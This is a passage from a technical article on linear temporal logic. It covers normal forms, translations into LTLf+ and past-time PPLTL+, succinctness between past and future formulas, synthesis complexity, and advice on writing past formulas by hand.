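| Random | 1.38 | 1.06 | 28.5 | 10.7 | 67 | 589 |
| Competition, size up to 100 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 65 | 867 |
| Competition, size 100 to 300 | 2.14 | 1.14 | 369.7 | 12.5 | 230 | 8,636 |
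| One W among many U | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 90 | 32,343 |
| U and W alternating | 193.6 | 27.9 | 744.3 | 73.3 | 11 | 54 |

The rules were between 5 and 360 times as fast, but often produced larger formulas. Some of this growth is repetition. If the program stores equal subformulas only once, the worst case among the larger competition formulas falls from 370 to 15. The mean growth on competition formulas is small because most formulas people write are already close to normal form. The experiment measures only normalisation, so it can't be used to tell whether faster rewriting or smaller output matters more for a program that then builds automata and solves a problem with them.

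### From normal form to formulas about prefixes

Evaluating the normalised formulas still requires looking ahead over the whole trace. LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, evaluates future operators on a finite sequence, starting from its first letter. LTLf+ puts the prefix quantifiers of PPLTL+ in front of such formulas. Aminof and colleagues proved that LTLf+ can express every LTL property but gave no translation, which Weinhuber and colleagues supplied in August 2026.

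The difficult case is GF σ where σ is a guarantee formula. One completed pattern can make σ true on every longer prefix, as in the earlier example of a robot that moves until it answers. The translation therefore uses tight(σ), which is true on a finite sequence if σ holds on that sequence but not on the same sequence without its last letter. To express the second condition, Weinhuber and colleagues rewrite σ so that every event it requires to happen eventually must happen before the last position. For example, F a becomes F(a ∧ ¬*last*), where *last* is true only at the last position.

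GF σ then becomes ∀∃ F(tight(σ)), which means infinitely many prefixes end exactly where some occurrence of σ first completes. Each starting position has at most one such end, so there are infinitely many ends if and only if σ holds at infinitely many positions. The case of FG π, where π is a safety formula, follows by negation.

The remaining part of each disjunct can contain a G inside a U, so there may be no single prefix that determines its truth value. But Weinhuber and colleagues keep a subformula G χ′ only if N contains the corresponding statement, so the checks in the same disjunct guarantee that χ′ holds from some point on. On every trace that passes these checks, the truth value on prefixes therefore eventually stays equal to the truth value on the whole trace, and the quantifier ∃∀ gives the right answer.

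All these steps take linear time once the formula is in normal form. For an original formula of length n, the resulting formula still has length 2^O(n) and the automaton is doubly exponential in size. Weinhuber and colleagues have implemented the translation on top of Spot, with a shortcut that skips normalisation for obligation formulas, but they report no running times.

The inner formulas are not yet past formulas. For example, FG d becomes ∃∀ G(*last* → d), whereas the past form has only d after the quantifier. A past equivalent always exists, because LTLf and past formulas describe the same sets of finite sequences. One way to find it is to turn each inner formula into a smallest automaton, with up to doubly exponentially many states, and then describe the automaton's states by past formulas. Esparza and colleagues credit Maler and Pnueli with a doubly exponential construction for this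 second step. Together, the two steps give a quadruply exponential bound.

A reward signal does not need this last translation, because the automaton for the inner formula can itself serve as the monitor. A past formula is useful if people need to read it, or if a program should store the monitor as a few bits with update rules instead of a list of states.

### Which form is shorter

Suppose people enter codes of n binary digits at the ward door. Fact s marks the step before each code, x gives the digits, and q marks the step before a final code. A prefix is good if the final code equals one of the earlier ones. With Xⁱ for X applied i times, an LTLf formula for this is

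F(s ∧ (X x ↔ F(q ∧ X x)) ∧ … ∧ (Xⁿ x ↔ F(q ∧ Xⁿ x))).

When q occurs, the monitor's state must record which of the 2ⁿ possible codes have appeared. There are 2^(2ⁿ) sets of codes, and for any two of them some final code is good after one and bad after the other, so the monitor needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. A past formula with k temporal operators has a monitor with at most 2^(k+1) states, so a past formula for this condition needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 temporal operators. For n = 20, the future formula has 441 temporal operators and any past formula has over a million.

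Reading sequences backwards turns X into Y, F into O and U into S. The mirror image of the formula above is therefore a past formula of the same length. It requires the code before q to equal some later code before s. No short LTLf formula can express this condition, because its mirror image would be a short past formula equivalent to the formula above, and none exists. So past formulas can be exponentially shorter than future ones, and future formulas exponentially shorter than past ones, as Aminof and colleagues also state.

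Mirroring a formula can change the size of its monitor, because a monitor reads only from left to right. In the mirrored example q comes first, so the monitor only has to store the code before q and the most recent n digits, which takes roughly 2^(2n) states. In the original example, the monitor has to store every candidate, because any of them could still matter. In general, the smallest monitor can be doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf formula but is at most singly exponential in the length of a past formula.

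### Why synthesis is cheaper for past formulas

In *synthesis*, a program controls some of the facts and an opponent controls the others. The task is to find a strategy for the program that satisfies the specification whatever the opponent does. The table compares the worst-case complexities that Aminof and colleagues give. EXPTIME means time exponential in a polynomial of the formula's length, 2EXPTIME means time doubly exponential in such a polynomial, and EXPSPACE means memory exponential in one. Each problem is among the hardest in the class shown.

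| Language | Synthesis | Satisfiability and model checking |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 2EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| LTLf+ | 2EXPTIME | EXPSPACE |
| PPLTL+ | EXPTIME | PSPACE |

For PPLTL+, the product of the monitors has exponentially many states. Solving the resulting game takes time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of quantified formulas, so the total time is exponential.

LTL synthesis is harder than PPLTL+ synthesis, even though both languages express the same properties. Complexity is measured relative to the length of the formula, and an LTL formula can become much longer in PPLTL+. If every LTL formula had a PPLTL+ equivalent of polynomial length, we could search through all PPLTL+ formulas up to that length, test each for equivalence, and solve the synthesis problem for one that passes. This would solve LTL synthesis in exponential time, which is impossible because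 some 2EXPTIME problems need more.

Aminof and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Nicolas Markey that PPLTL+ can also be exponentially shorter than LTL. Past form is therefore a good choice for requirements that are short in it, but translating a long LTL specification into it may not save any work.

The last column matters for finding mistakes, because checking whether a specification contradicts itself means testing satisfiability. In the worst case this test is harder for LTLf+ than for LTL, so it is better to run it on the original LTL formula before translating.

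### Writing past formulas directly

Aminof and colleagues recommend specifying requirements directly through prefixes. Their reasons are computational, and they don't test which form people find easier to read. Their examples do suggest where past formulas are convenient. One concerns an action a with two possible effects: if the robot takes it infinitely often under condition c, each effect e must occur infinitely often. The two languages express "a now, after c at the previous step, with effect e" as follows:

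- LTLf+: ∀∃ F(c ∧ X(a ∧ *last* ∧ e))
- PPLTL+: ∀∃(Y c ∧ a ∧ e)

The past version is shorter because it already refers to the end of the prefix, which the future version has to mark with *last*. But for "every request gets an answer", the future formula G(r → F a) is closer to the English sentence, and GF((¬r) wS a) needs an explanation.

As described earlier, past formulas are easy to get wrong at the start of a trace, where S and wS differ, and future formulas are easy to get wrong in their outer operators, as in FG(F a).

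For most common requirements, it seems best to write the past formula by hand and keep the future formula as a check. General normalisation is rarely necessary, because nearly all the specification patterns that Spot classifies need only one past formula. To check the handwritten version, a program can search for a trace on which the two formulas disagree. This is again a satisfiability problem and needs only polynomial memory. For example, if someone writes S instead of wS in the response formula, the search can return the trace with no requests and no answers.
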